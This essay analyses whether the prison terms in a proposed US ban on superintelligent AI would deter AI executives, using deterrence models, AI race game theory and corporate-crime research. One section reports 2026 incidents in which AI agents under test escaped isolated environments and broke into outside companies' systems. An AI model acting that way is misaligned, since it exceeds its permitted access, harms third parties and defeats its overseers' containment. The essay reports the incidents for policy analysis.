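# Whether the Threat of Prison Would Deter AI Executives Who Believe the Future Is at Stake

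## The proposed prison terms and the people they are aimed at

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly place duties on companies and fine those that neglect them. In September 2026 two members of the United States Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for people responsible for building the most advanced AI systems. The proposal relies partly on deterrence, which means preventing an offence by making people expect punishment for it. But some of the people it would have to deter are heads of AI companies who say they are building a technology that will decide humanity's future. The question is whether a leader who believes this would obey a law to avoid prison.

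Criminologists divide expected punishment into certainty, or how likely it is, and severity, or how harsh it is, and measure the two separately. A 20-year maximum concerns only severity. Certainty depends on whether investigators discover the violation, prosecutors bring a case, a jury convicts, and the sentence stands.

Politicians can sometimes undo a prison sentence. A pardon, granted by a head of state or governor, forgives an offence and ends its criminal penalties. President Trump, for example, pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in 2025. A commutation shortens a sentence but leaves the conviction standing. Deterrence depends on expected clemency, which is the chance, as the offender sees it beforehand, that a pardon, commutation or amnesty will lift the penalty. Officials can also spare a favoured person by dropping a case, enforcing a law weakly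 or agreeing to a friendly settlement. Here, "political protection" means all such help short of a pardon.

Prison can also prevent further offences through incapacitation, which means removing the offender's ability to commit them. A ban from office or closure of the project can do the same. Incapacitation does not depend on fear of punishment, so a law that fails to deter a leader can still be used to stop him later.

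How much the threat of prison deters a leader depends greatly on why he or she would break the law. A profit-motivated offender does it for money, career or the firm's earnings. A conviction offender does it because he or she believes a cause requires it ("conviction" here means belief, not a guilty verdict). Many AI executives fit neither description neatly. A mission-driven leader is an executive who acts largely for an outcome he or she thinks very important, whatever the personal gain. Such a leader can also be law-abiding, rich and ambitious, and becomes a conviction offender only by breaking the law for the mission's sake. No AI executive has yet faced a criminal ban of this kind, so we can only infer how one would react from executives who offended for money and people who offended for a cause.

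### What the bill would forbid

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate. Superintelligence broadly means AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, but statutes and bills define it differently, and the two sponsors changed their own definition within three weeks. Their first one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, which survives as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the definition to systems that exceed human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing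 the federal government.

The change from "match" to "exceed" affects what a prosecutor would have to prove. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model named Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that performs about as well as people across most intellectual tasks, so his statement would have come close to admitting a violation under the earlier wording. Under the later wording, a prosecutor would also have to show that the model exceeds human performance.

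The bill bans more than superintelligence itself. Del Schlangen, in a November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes its provisions on any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six such traits, and use inside the company counts as deployment. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers.

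Those verbs cover many people besides the engineers who train a model. An investor funds it, a company that keeps the finished model on its servers possesses it, and a laboratory that runs it only for its own research deploys it. A leader therefore could not comply by keeping a model from the public while still using it in-house, the use that would matter most to a leader who cared more about the technology than about sales.

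The bill would also pause the development of other advanced systems until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models that met certain technical criteria. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could inspect models before release and order dangerous ones to be taken offline, modified or disabled. Inspection bears on the certainty of punishment because it would raise the chance that officials discover a violation, though discovery does not oblige a prosecutor to act.

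### Who could go to prison

According to Tom's Guide, the criminal penalties would apply to certain company decision-makers and to unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law. An ordinary engineer at a large laboratory does not obviously belong to either group. The penalties would include fines and up to 20 years in prison.

Recklessness is a lower standard than intent. In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Prosecutors would have to prove that an executive knew there was a serious chance of building a forbidden system and carried on without good reason, but not that the executive set out to build one.

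Under this standard, an executive who has said in public that his models are speeding up AI research, or that they may escape control, has supplied evidence of what he knew and has a weaker defence than one who dismissed such worries. If mission-driven leaders are also the ones who talk most about the stakes, the mental element of the offence would be easiest to prove against them, and their lawyers would have reason to advise them to stop talking about the risks.

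NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* names the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic as people the bill could send to prison. Congress would first have to pass the bill, and the executives would have to violate it afterwards, because the US Constitution bars Congress from punishing acts that were lawful when people did them. The bill's ban on possession limits this protection. Keeping a forbidden model after the law took effect would presumably be a new offence, even if the company had trained it before then.

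For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Companies could also lose their authorisation to operate, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. These measures work by incapacitation, which does not depend on what the company's leader believes. A leader willing to go to prison for the mission would still lose the models and the organisation. The measures may even deter such a leader better than prison would, because they threaten the project, which he values more than his own comfort.

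The 20-year maximum only loosely matches the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, to which Sanders and Casar compare it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years, and up to life. A separate federal offence, helping the nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power, does carry a 20-year maximum. The AI bill therefore has a lighter sentence than the central nuclear offence, but it would cover people who were reckless as well as those who knew what they were making.

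### The sponsors' case and the charge of overbreadth

The sponsors' case for the bill starts from promises that they say AI companies have not kept. Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, recalled that Meta had promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if they could no longer operate their systems safely. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pausing or delaying new models in similar circumstances. The office then listed incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' systems. It claimed that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its promises. On this argument, a prison term gives a leader a personal reason to do what the company had voluntarily promised.

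Schlangen objects that the bill would criminalise systems already in use. His best evidence is the sponsors' release of 23 September, in which they wrote that current models can hack past restrictions and automate research to build smarter AI. The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By its estimate, Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks had become roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen concedes that it is arguable whether a doubling amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but the ban on systems that automate research has no such qualifier.

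Tom's Guide reads the bill more calmly, saying it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both readings can be true, because a consumer chatbot with modest abilities might well escape the ban, while the models that leading laboratories use to build their next models probably would not. Schlangen seems to be right about the bill's coverage of the systems that matter most.

The law's breadth fits the sponsors' aim of halting such systems, but it poses a problem for deterrence. The threat of punishment can influence people only if they can tell which acts would bring it on. If every leading laboratory were in violation on the day the law took effect, executives could learn little from the statute about how to avoid prison, and much would depend on whom prosecutors chose to charge. American courts can also strike down a criminal law as unconstitutional if it leaves ordinary people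 guessing at what it forbids. Phrases such as "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate" would invite that challenge.

The bill was still in committee in early November 2026. In September, the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, despite endorsements from several employees of AI companies. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The day before the sponsors introduced the bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in". He appeared to be using the word to mean AI in general, but he clearly opposed restrictions. If Congress does not pass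 the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In a later interview, released on 11 November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He suggested that it might attract some Republicans. Schlangen reports that when Casar was asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing Act. The Act gives little guidance, because it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. It is unclear whether a narrower bill would keep the 20-year maximum.

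### Penalties in current AI law

Unlike the proposals, existing laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act contain no prison terms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's act covers much more, from banned uses of AI to duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

| Law | Position in November 2026 | Heaviest penalties | Who enforces them |
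|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties applying in stages | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; up to €15 million or 3% for makers of general-purpose models | National authorities; the European Commission for general-purpose models |
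| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in committee | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals; dissolution for companies | Federal authorities |

The EU Act's own sanctions are financial, though it leaves member states to write some of their own penalty rules, so national law could add to these figures. The penalties in the two American statutes are small. Sanders and Casar speak of companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and a $1 million penalty is negligible by comparison. The European percentages would hurt more, but the company still pays, and its shareholders bear most of the loss.

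Federal policy is lighter still. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may share models with the government before release, a process that ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme or face a fine of at least $1 million a day, which is at least $365 million over a year. The programme would cover projects that move toward superintelligence, including systems able to modify themselves to escape human control, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*. The bill addresses much the same technology as Sanders and Casar's proposal, but its penalty is a fine. The Senate has not debated it on the floor.

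An executive can weigh a fine against the value of the project, and the company can raise the money to pay it, but nobody else can serve the executive's prison sentence. That is the strongest reason to think prison might deter executives when fines do not, and it applies as much to those motivated by profit as to those motivated by a mission.

### The 2026 break-ins and existing criminal law

The incidents the sponsors cite might seem to call for prosecution under existing laws. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It later acknowledged that the system had also reached four other publicly available services. More than 1,000 agents took part, according to Sanders's office, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.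 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test set-up gave it internet access.

Sanders's office describes these episodes as violations of the law. No criminal charge against an AI executive over any of them was publicly known by November 2026, because the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally gain access to a computer without authorisation. A court cannot convict an AI agent. The staff who ran the tests appear to have meant the agents to stay inside a closed environment, and their chief executive, several levels up, is even less likely to have intended a break-in. The statute covers reckless damage only when it follows an intentional intrusion. A prosecutor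 could try to charge the company instead, since American law holds companies liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, but this normally requires an employee who committed the crime.

An executive who allowed the same kind of test to continue after the July disclosures could no longer claim ignorance of the danger. But knowing about the danger is not the same as intending to break into someone's computer, and the Act contains no general offence of recklessly letting software do so. An executive who lied to federal investigators about an incident would commit a crime, but the punishment would be for lying rather than for the incident.

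The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would avoid these difficulties by making it a crime to build or keep the system, whether or not it ever harmed anybody. Recklessness would be enough. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a particular executive intended a particular intrusion. Schlangen complains, accurately, that the bill bans systems for what they could do and not for harm they have done. That same feature would make the threat of prison credible against a chief executive, who is rarely close enough to an incident to have intended it.

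### Punishing individuals through a treaty

A determined leader could respond to a ban in one country by working in another. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to keep superintelligence from being built anywhere. In their summary, they do not demand that other governments imprison violators.

Arms control has a precedent for such a demand. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, or any of its nationals abroad, to do what the convention forbids states to do. A chemist with a forbidden project therefore gains little by moving from one member state to another, at least in principle. Each state decides how long the sentence should be. The law that the US Congress passed in 1998 to comply with the convention allows imprisonment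 for any term of years.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, has no equivalent of Article VII. The convention, which opened for signature in 2024, commits its parties to appropriate "legislative, administrative or other measures" and lets them choose which. This omission is unsurprising because the convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not ban a class of systems. A treaty that did ban superintelligence would need a clause closer to Article VII to make individual leaders expect punishment wherever they worked. Otherwise a leader with enough money and willing investors could make punishment less certain by relocating, and a longer sentence at home would do little to prevent that.

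## How expected punishment is weighed against very large stakes

A leader who moves his laboratory abroad to escape a ban has weighed what he could gain by continuing against what he could lose. The economist Gary Becker published the standard account of this calculation in 1968. In the article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), he assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose.

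Suppose an offence is worth G to someone, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment would be as bad as losing S. In its simplest form, Becker's rule is that the person offends if G is greater than p × S. If a fraud is worth 10 and prison would be as bad as losing 50, a 10% chance of conviction makes the expected penalty 5, so the person commits the fraud. A 30% chance raises the expected penalty to 15, which is enough to deter them. This version assumes that the person is indifferent to risk, though Becker also allowed for people who like or dislike it.

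Becker defined the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so the gain, G, can include the value an executive puts on changing the future.

### Adapting the rule to a ban on AI

In Becker's formula, offenders keep the gain even if they are convicted, like a thief who has already spent the money. But an AI project takes months or years, and the authorities may be able to shut it down before it achieves anything. Let p be the chance that they catch the leader and stop the project in time. The leader then gets G only with probability 1 − p.

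Let r be the chance of clemency that the leader expects. If he is caught, his average prison cost is then (1 − r)S. Dissolving the company would also end its lawful work, along with whatever good he thought that work was doing. Call this harm to the mission M. It does not include the loss of G, which the factor 1 − p already covers. The leader offends if:

(1 − p)G > p[(1 − r)S + M]

The left side is what the leader expects to gain, and the right side is what he expects to lose. All the values are the leader's own estimates, so if he wrongly believes that inspectors will never find his project, he will behave as though p were close to zero.

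### A profit-motivated executive and a mission-driven one

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these values in an AI executive.

Suppose a profit-motivated executive would gain 10 from an offence, but would lose 50 if he went to prison and 5 from the harm to his company. He thinks there is a 30% chance that the authorities will catch him in time. With no chance of clemency, he expects to gain 7 and lose 16.5, so he obeys the law. If he thinks there is an 80% chance of clemency, his expected loss falls to 4.5, so he offends. He would offend at any chance of clemency above about 63%.

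Suppose a mission-driven leader dreads prison just as much but values the outcome at 1,000 and counts losing the organisation as a loss of 200. At the same 30% chance of detection, he expects to gain 700 and lose at most 75, so he breaks the law whether or not he expects a pardon. At that chance of detection, the threat would deter him only if he dreaded prison more than 40 times as much as he does.

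Better detection can deter the same leader when a harsher sentence cannot. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that the authorities will stop him in time, his expected gain falls to 100. Even if he is sure of a pardon, he expects to lose 180 from the harm to the mission, so he obeys.

Rearranging the rule gives the chance of timely detection above which each leader would obey:

| Leader | No clemency expected | 80% chance of clemency | Certain clemency |
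|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-motivated (G = 10, S = 50, M = 5) | 15% | 40% | 67% |
| Mission-driven (G = 1,000, S = 50, M = 200) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Mission-driven, but the organisation survives (G = 1,000, S = 50, M = 0) | 95% | 99% | 100% |

Pardons matter most for people whose expected gain and expected loss are close. Certain clemency raises the detection rate needed to deter the profit-motivated executive from 15% to 67%, but adds only about three percentage points for the mission-driven leader. Early detection and the loss of the project matter much more to the leader. Political protection could therefore weaken the law more than a pardon for the leader alone. If officials also spared the company, M would shrink, and if they discouraged inspections, p would fall.

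Becker noted a widespread belief that the chance of conviction influences offenders more than the punishment does, and cited early studies of seven serious crimes in which it usually did. In his model, this can be true only if offenders like risk. In the adapted rule, it is also true of people who are neutral about risk, because timely detection takes away the gain as well as imposing the penalty. At 30% detection, the mission-driven leader's expected gain exceeds his expected loss by 625. Making prison a fifth worse reduces that surplus to 622, while making detection a fifth more likely reduces it to 550.

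The gain of 1,000 is arbitrary, and some leaders may put it far higher. If G were a million and the other values stayed the same, the authorities would need to catch the leader more than 99.9% of the time, which no inspectorate could promise. But M might rise along with G. A leader who believes that his company's lawful work also serves humanity's future would lose much more if it were closed. If M were 200,000, the required detection rate would return to about 83%. A law could therefore deter leaders better if it left their companies an authorised way to pursue the same mission.

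### How rivals change the gain

G is how much better the leader thinks the future will be if he commits the offence than if he obeys the law, so it depends on whether he expects someone else to build the system. If he expects nobody else to, he compares a future with the system to one without it, but if he expects a rival to build it anyway, he compares a future with his own system to one with the rival's.

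*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which every team expects someone to finish. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

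A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If both sides would take the same precautions, the gain from winning instead of letting the rival win is s × e, where s is the winner's chance of success. With an 80% chance of success and enmity of 0.5, the gain is 0.4. Benefits that would come from either side's success, such as new medicines, do not affect this gain, and neither do risks that either side would run.

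The calculation changes if the leader thinks he would be more careful than the rival. Suppose he puts his own chance of success at 90% and the rival's at 50%. Even if he feels no enmity toward the rival, breaking the law is then worth 0.4 to him, because he believes he is reducing the chance of disaster. A leader could hold this view sincerely and without wanting power, but it is also a convenient view, since every competitor can think the same of himself.

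The race gives leaders reason to fear careless rivals. In one version of the model, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If skill can vary as much as safety and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show why a law that removes most of the competitors could weaken the motive of those who remain.

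They also suggest that pardons could affect committed leaders indirectly. Even if a mission-driven leader doesn't care about his own chance of clemency, he has a stronger reason to go ahead if he thinks profit-motivated rivals will do so because they expect pardons.

Tan (2025) argued in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of an AI system need not make a leader stop building it. If a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally and a rival is going to run the risk anyway, each competitor expects the same harm whether it builds or waits. The size of the catastrophe then doesn't affect that choice, and the first to build the system still gains the advantage.

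Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a less bleak conclusion about two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits. A pattern of behaviour is stable if neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, either racing or slowing down can be stable at intermediate risk, and the firms slow down when the risk is high because racing is no longer stable. These firms care only about profit, so a sufficiently dangerous technology could restrain profit-motivated leaders without any threat of prison.

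Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found something similar for two rival states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assuming a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If a state thinks losing control would be harmful enough, pausing is in its own interest. Over a middle range of harm, which they call "Trust", it is better off pausing only if its rival pauses too.

These models differ mainly on whether one competitor's restraint achieves anything. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down may find that its rival does too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly disputes that racing is always the better choice, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A leader who treats his rival's progress as fixed may therefore overestimate the gain from breaking the law.

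There is a little behavioural evidence that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Playing an experimental game is very different from running a laboratory, but the result suggests that a law would have the most difficulty deterring companies that think they are losing.

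### What a verified halt would do

If a leader knew that his rivals had stopped, he would compare building his system now with waiting, rather than comparing his system with theirs. If he thinks his system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, building it is worth 0.5 to him on the scale from 0 to 1 that Armstrong and colleagues use. If he values waiting for a safer version at 0.7, G is −0.2, and he would obey without any threat of punishment. But if an equally dangerous rival were certain to go ahead, the same leader with enmity of 0.5 would gain 0.25 by getting there first, so he would build his system despite being just as afraid of a disaster.

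An executive has to believe that his rivals have stopped too, which is why verification matters. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information generally increased the danger. In the example above, with two teams at maximum enmity, letting them see each other's skill raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. The findings differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a level of safety only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only cut corners, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other's moves. Inspectors who report to the government could improve detection without telling each company how close its competitors are, though leaders would still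 need to know that the others had stopped.

A halt would not change the mind of a leader who thinks the technology is safe and that delay will lead to deaths, because his G would stay positive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty against superintelligence would probably need little enforcement if states are rational and each prefers mutual restraint to a race. That argument does not apply to anyone without that preference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort, partly to deter states that wrongly expect the technology to be beneficial. Both papers concern governments, and for a company the nearest equivalent to an airstrike is forced closure.

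### Punishment that comes too late

The adapted rule assumes that a leader who finishes his project goes free. Suppose instead that prosecutors always convict him afterwards and he serves the full sentence. For the profit-motivated executive, success would be worth 10 minus 50, or -40, so he would obey. For the mission-driven leader, it would be worth 1,000 minus 50, or 950. With a 30% chance that the authorities stop him first, his expected gain is still 665, against an expected loss of 75. Prison after the project is finished therefore deters the executive but hardly affects the leader, because he would already have achieved his goal.

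The punishment might also never come. In Tan's model, the first developer of human-level AI gains decisive military, political and economic dominance over its rivals. If that happened, a leader who controlled the system might be too powerful to arrest, or the government might depend on him too much to prosecute him. If the system worked, he might also be too popular to punish. A catastrophe could also leave no court to try him.

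Tan recognised that nobody could enforce liability after an existential catastrophe, but thought that the threat could still deter beforehand. At release, a developer cannot know whether courts would survive a failure. A penalty that falls on one developer alone also does not cancel out as a shared disaster does, which is an argument for personal punishment. But in Tan's two-player model, private liability removes the incentive to deploy recklessly only if it reaches twice the loss that a single player would suffer in the catastrophe, and no prison term comes close to that.

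Deterrence therefore depends on detecting the project before it succeeds, and the time available to do so may shrink. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause agreed by two countries while their stocks of computing power keep growing. In his illustrative scenario, computing power doubles every six months. If the country that starts behind cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it cheated two years later, it would need under six months, because the capability gap would be the same but it would have more computing power.

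A company hiding a project could benefit in the same way. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of finding it. They would have a 93% chance of finding it within a year, which is enough to deter the mission-driven leader in the table. If the project took only six months, the chance would be 74%, which is not enough. An inspection programme that deterred him at first could stop doing so within a few years, even if the law and the inspectors' effort stayed the same.

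### How people depart from the calculation

People give less weight to costs further in the future. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, calculated that for someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, doubling a sentence from five years to ten makes it only 62% worse. By the same arithmetic, going from ten years to 20 adds just 39%. They also suggested that the first year of prison might be the worst, because much of the humiliation and stigma comes from being imprisoned at all. Their article is theoretical, but if they are right, a 20-year maximum adds much less to S than its length implies, and a short sentence that executives thought likely could deter them better.

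Discounting also reduces the present value of the mission's success. At the same 10% rate, a gain of 1,000 five years away is worth about 620 today. Some mission-driven leaders would count the full 1,000, because they believe future lives matter as much as present ones.

Few people feel stakes in proportion to their size, though. Someone who says that billions of lives depend on a decision does not usually feel a billion times the concern he would feel for one. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Suppose it reduces both G and M tenfold for the mission-driven leader, to 100 and 20, while his dread of prison remains at 50. He would then obey once the detection rate reached 59% if he expected no clemency, or 83% if he were sure of it. He is much closer to being deterred than his speeches suggest, and the prospect of a pardon does affect whether he obeys.

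Executives may also fear prison more than any such sum allows. In *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels*, Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011) drew on their experience at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes companies that secretly fix prices, to report that individuals "would gladly pay whatever they have to stay out of prison". They also quoted a lawyer's remark that for business people "conventional risk-reward analysis breaks down when the risk is jail". If this fear were strong enough, S would be so large that even a mission-driven leader might obey when the risk of detection was modest.

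That evidence comes from prosecutors who favour prison terms, and it largely describes people they had already caught. An executive who would give up everything to avoid prison once investigators arrive may hardly have thought about it when he broke the law. Werden and colleagues themselves noted that individuals tend to put too much weight on immediate gains and to be too optimistic about escaping detection, and fear of prison can't deter people who don't think they might go there.

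The calculation also leaves out respect for the law. Becker allowed for this by including a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act" among the influences on offending, and suggested that education might make people more law-abiding. An executive who believes AI will determine humanity's future may still think that the decision is not his to make and that it is wrong to defy a democratic legislature. He may then obey even when the expected gain from breaking the law is far larger than the expected loss.

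## What the threat of prison does to profit-motivated executives

Respect for the law restrains ordinary executives too, so it is hard to tell how much of their obedience comes from fear of prison. In theory, that fear should work well on them. Companies exist to pursue gains and keep down costs, as *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* points out, and their executives have status, income and reputations to lose. They also tend to have a lawful way to get what they want. A manager who could make money by fixing prices can still make some by competing, so obeying the law costs him only the difference. But the same article concludes that legal threats affect corporate behaviour less than this reasoning predicts.

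### Getting caught and going to prison

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the general research on deterrence in a 2013 essay. The US National Institute of Justice's summary of it, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". If offenders think they are unlikely to be caught, even very harsh penalties do little to deter them. Tyler (2024) likewise ranks likelihood first among the influences on compliance, followed by the speed and then the severity of punishment.

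Being caught still has to lead to something unpleasant, but not necessarily a long prison sentence. In a later chapter, *Deterrence* (2017), Nagin suggested that the certainty of being caught may matter more than the severity of the punishment partly because of informal consequences such as other people's disapproval. If so, certainty should matter even more for executives than for people with less standing to lose.

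Most research on severity, though, compares longer sentences with shorter ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would introduce prison in a field where companies now face only fines, and evidence about that kind of change has to come from research on corporate crime.

### What managers say they would do

Researchers can't observe the crimes that executives decide not to commit, so they describe a situation in which a manager breaks the law and ask people in business how likely they would be to do the same. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson published such a study in 1996, covering price-fixing, bribery, sales fraud and pollution. They measured what respondents thought they and their firm would lose or gain from the offence, how ashamed respondents would feel, and how wrong they thought the offence was.

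Threats of punishment affected people's intentions mainly when their moral objections were weak. For people who thought the act seriously wrong, the costs and benefits were "virtually superfluous". Prison may therefore mainly deter a fairly small group, the managers whose consciences would not already have stopped them. Werden and colleagues, the Justice Department officials who described executives' dread of prison, argue that the threat of punishment and moral objections are linked, because a prison sentence expresses society's condemnation more clearly than a fine does.

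Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, found even less direct effect. They gave 78 managers and business students scenarios about price-fixing, pollution and bribery, and told them the legal consequences. The threat of legal action did not directly change how willing people were to offend, but it had an indirect effect by changing how wrong they thought the act was and what other consequences they expected if people found out.

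Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) found a larger role for the law in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, which surveyed two groups of business managers about two environmental offences. The two most effective restraints were credible legal sanctions and the prospect that people who mattered to the manager inside the firm would find out. They also noted that, in earlier scenario studies, managers expected punishment to harm them most when the law targeted individuals and not just the company.

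In these studies, much of the deterrence comes from disgrace and conscience, but the findings differ on how much the law adds. All of them measure what people say about imaginary crimes. Someone filling in a questionnaire feels no pressure from investors and has no incentive to admit that he would break the law. The respondents were also mostly managers or students, who have less power than a chief executive and less protection if something goes wrong.

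### What changes companies' behaviour

The broadest attempt to measure real effects is *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies. It sorted them into law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Regulatory policy alone significantly reduced offending by companies, though the result varied with the type of study and how researchers measured the effect. Neither law nor punitive sanctions had a significant effect alone. *What Works?* recommended a mixture of measures, like "responsive regulation", in which an agency starts with persuasion and becomes harsher with firms that do not comply.

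Those results do not show that prison fails to deter. A company cannot serve a prison sentence, so its response to sanctions is weak evidence of how its chief executive would respond to one. An estimate can also be statistically insignificant because it rests on few or inconsistent studies. Schell-Busey and colleagues complained that researchers define corporate crime in different ways and seldom evaluate specific programmes. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised their diligence but thought the available studies were limited for most of the tests in the meta-analysis.

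The same team had published a longer version, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), after searching the literature in the summer of 2012. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews for reliability in its evidence database, gives the 2014 review a high confidence rating and the 2016 article a low one. The higher-rated version predates most of the recent experiments with prison for chief executives.

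Research on environmental enforcement suggests why regulators may succeed where penalties alone do not. Simpson and colleagues describe research finding that US Coast Guard inspections and monitoring reduced oil spills, and that the frequency of inspection mattered more than the severity of the penalty. Their earlier work on water pollution found little sign that either inspections or sanctions stopped companies from reoffending, but a broader review found that environmental enforcement deterred both past offenders and other firms.

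### Cartels and the American border

Price-fixing is the best-documented case of business people facing prison. Competitors who secretly agree on prices or divide up customers form a cartel. The United States has allowed prison for doing this since 1890, but nobody served time for it in the first 70 years, according to Werden and colleagues. Congress made it a felony in 1974 and raised the maximum sentence to ten years in 2004.

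Officials believe the threat now works. In *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011), Werden, Hammond and Barnett reported that members of international cartels had told the Antitrust Division "on numerous occasions" about global schemes that excluded the United States. The participants said they feared going to jail. If so, the threat of prison kept them from breaking the law in the United States while they broke it in countries where they risked only fines.

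That would be close to a natural experiment, but officials' recollections cannot establish it. Werden and colleagues do not name the cartels or say how many there were. The people they interviewed also had a reason to say that they had left America out, because US prosecutors could charge much less if a cartel did not affect American customers. Cartels in the United States also risk lawsuits from their victims, who can sue for three times their losses, often in large class actions. Fear of those lawsuits could have kept some companies away even if their executives had never thought about prison.

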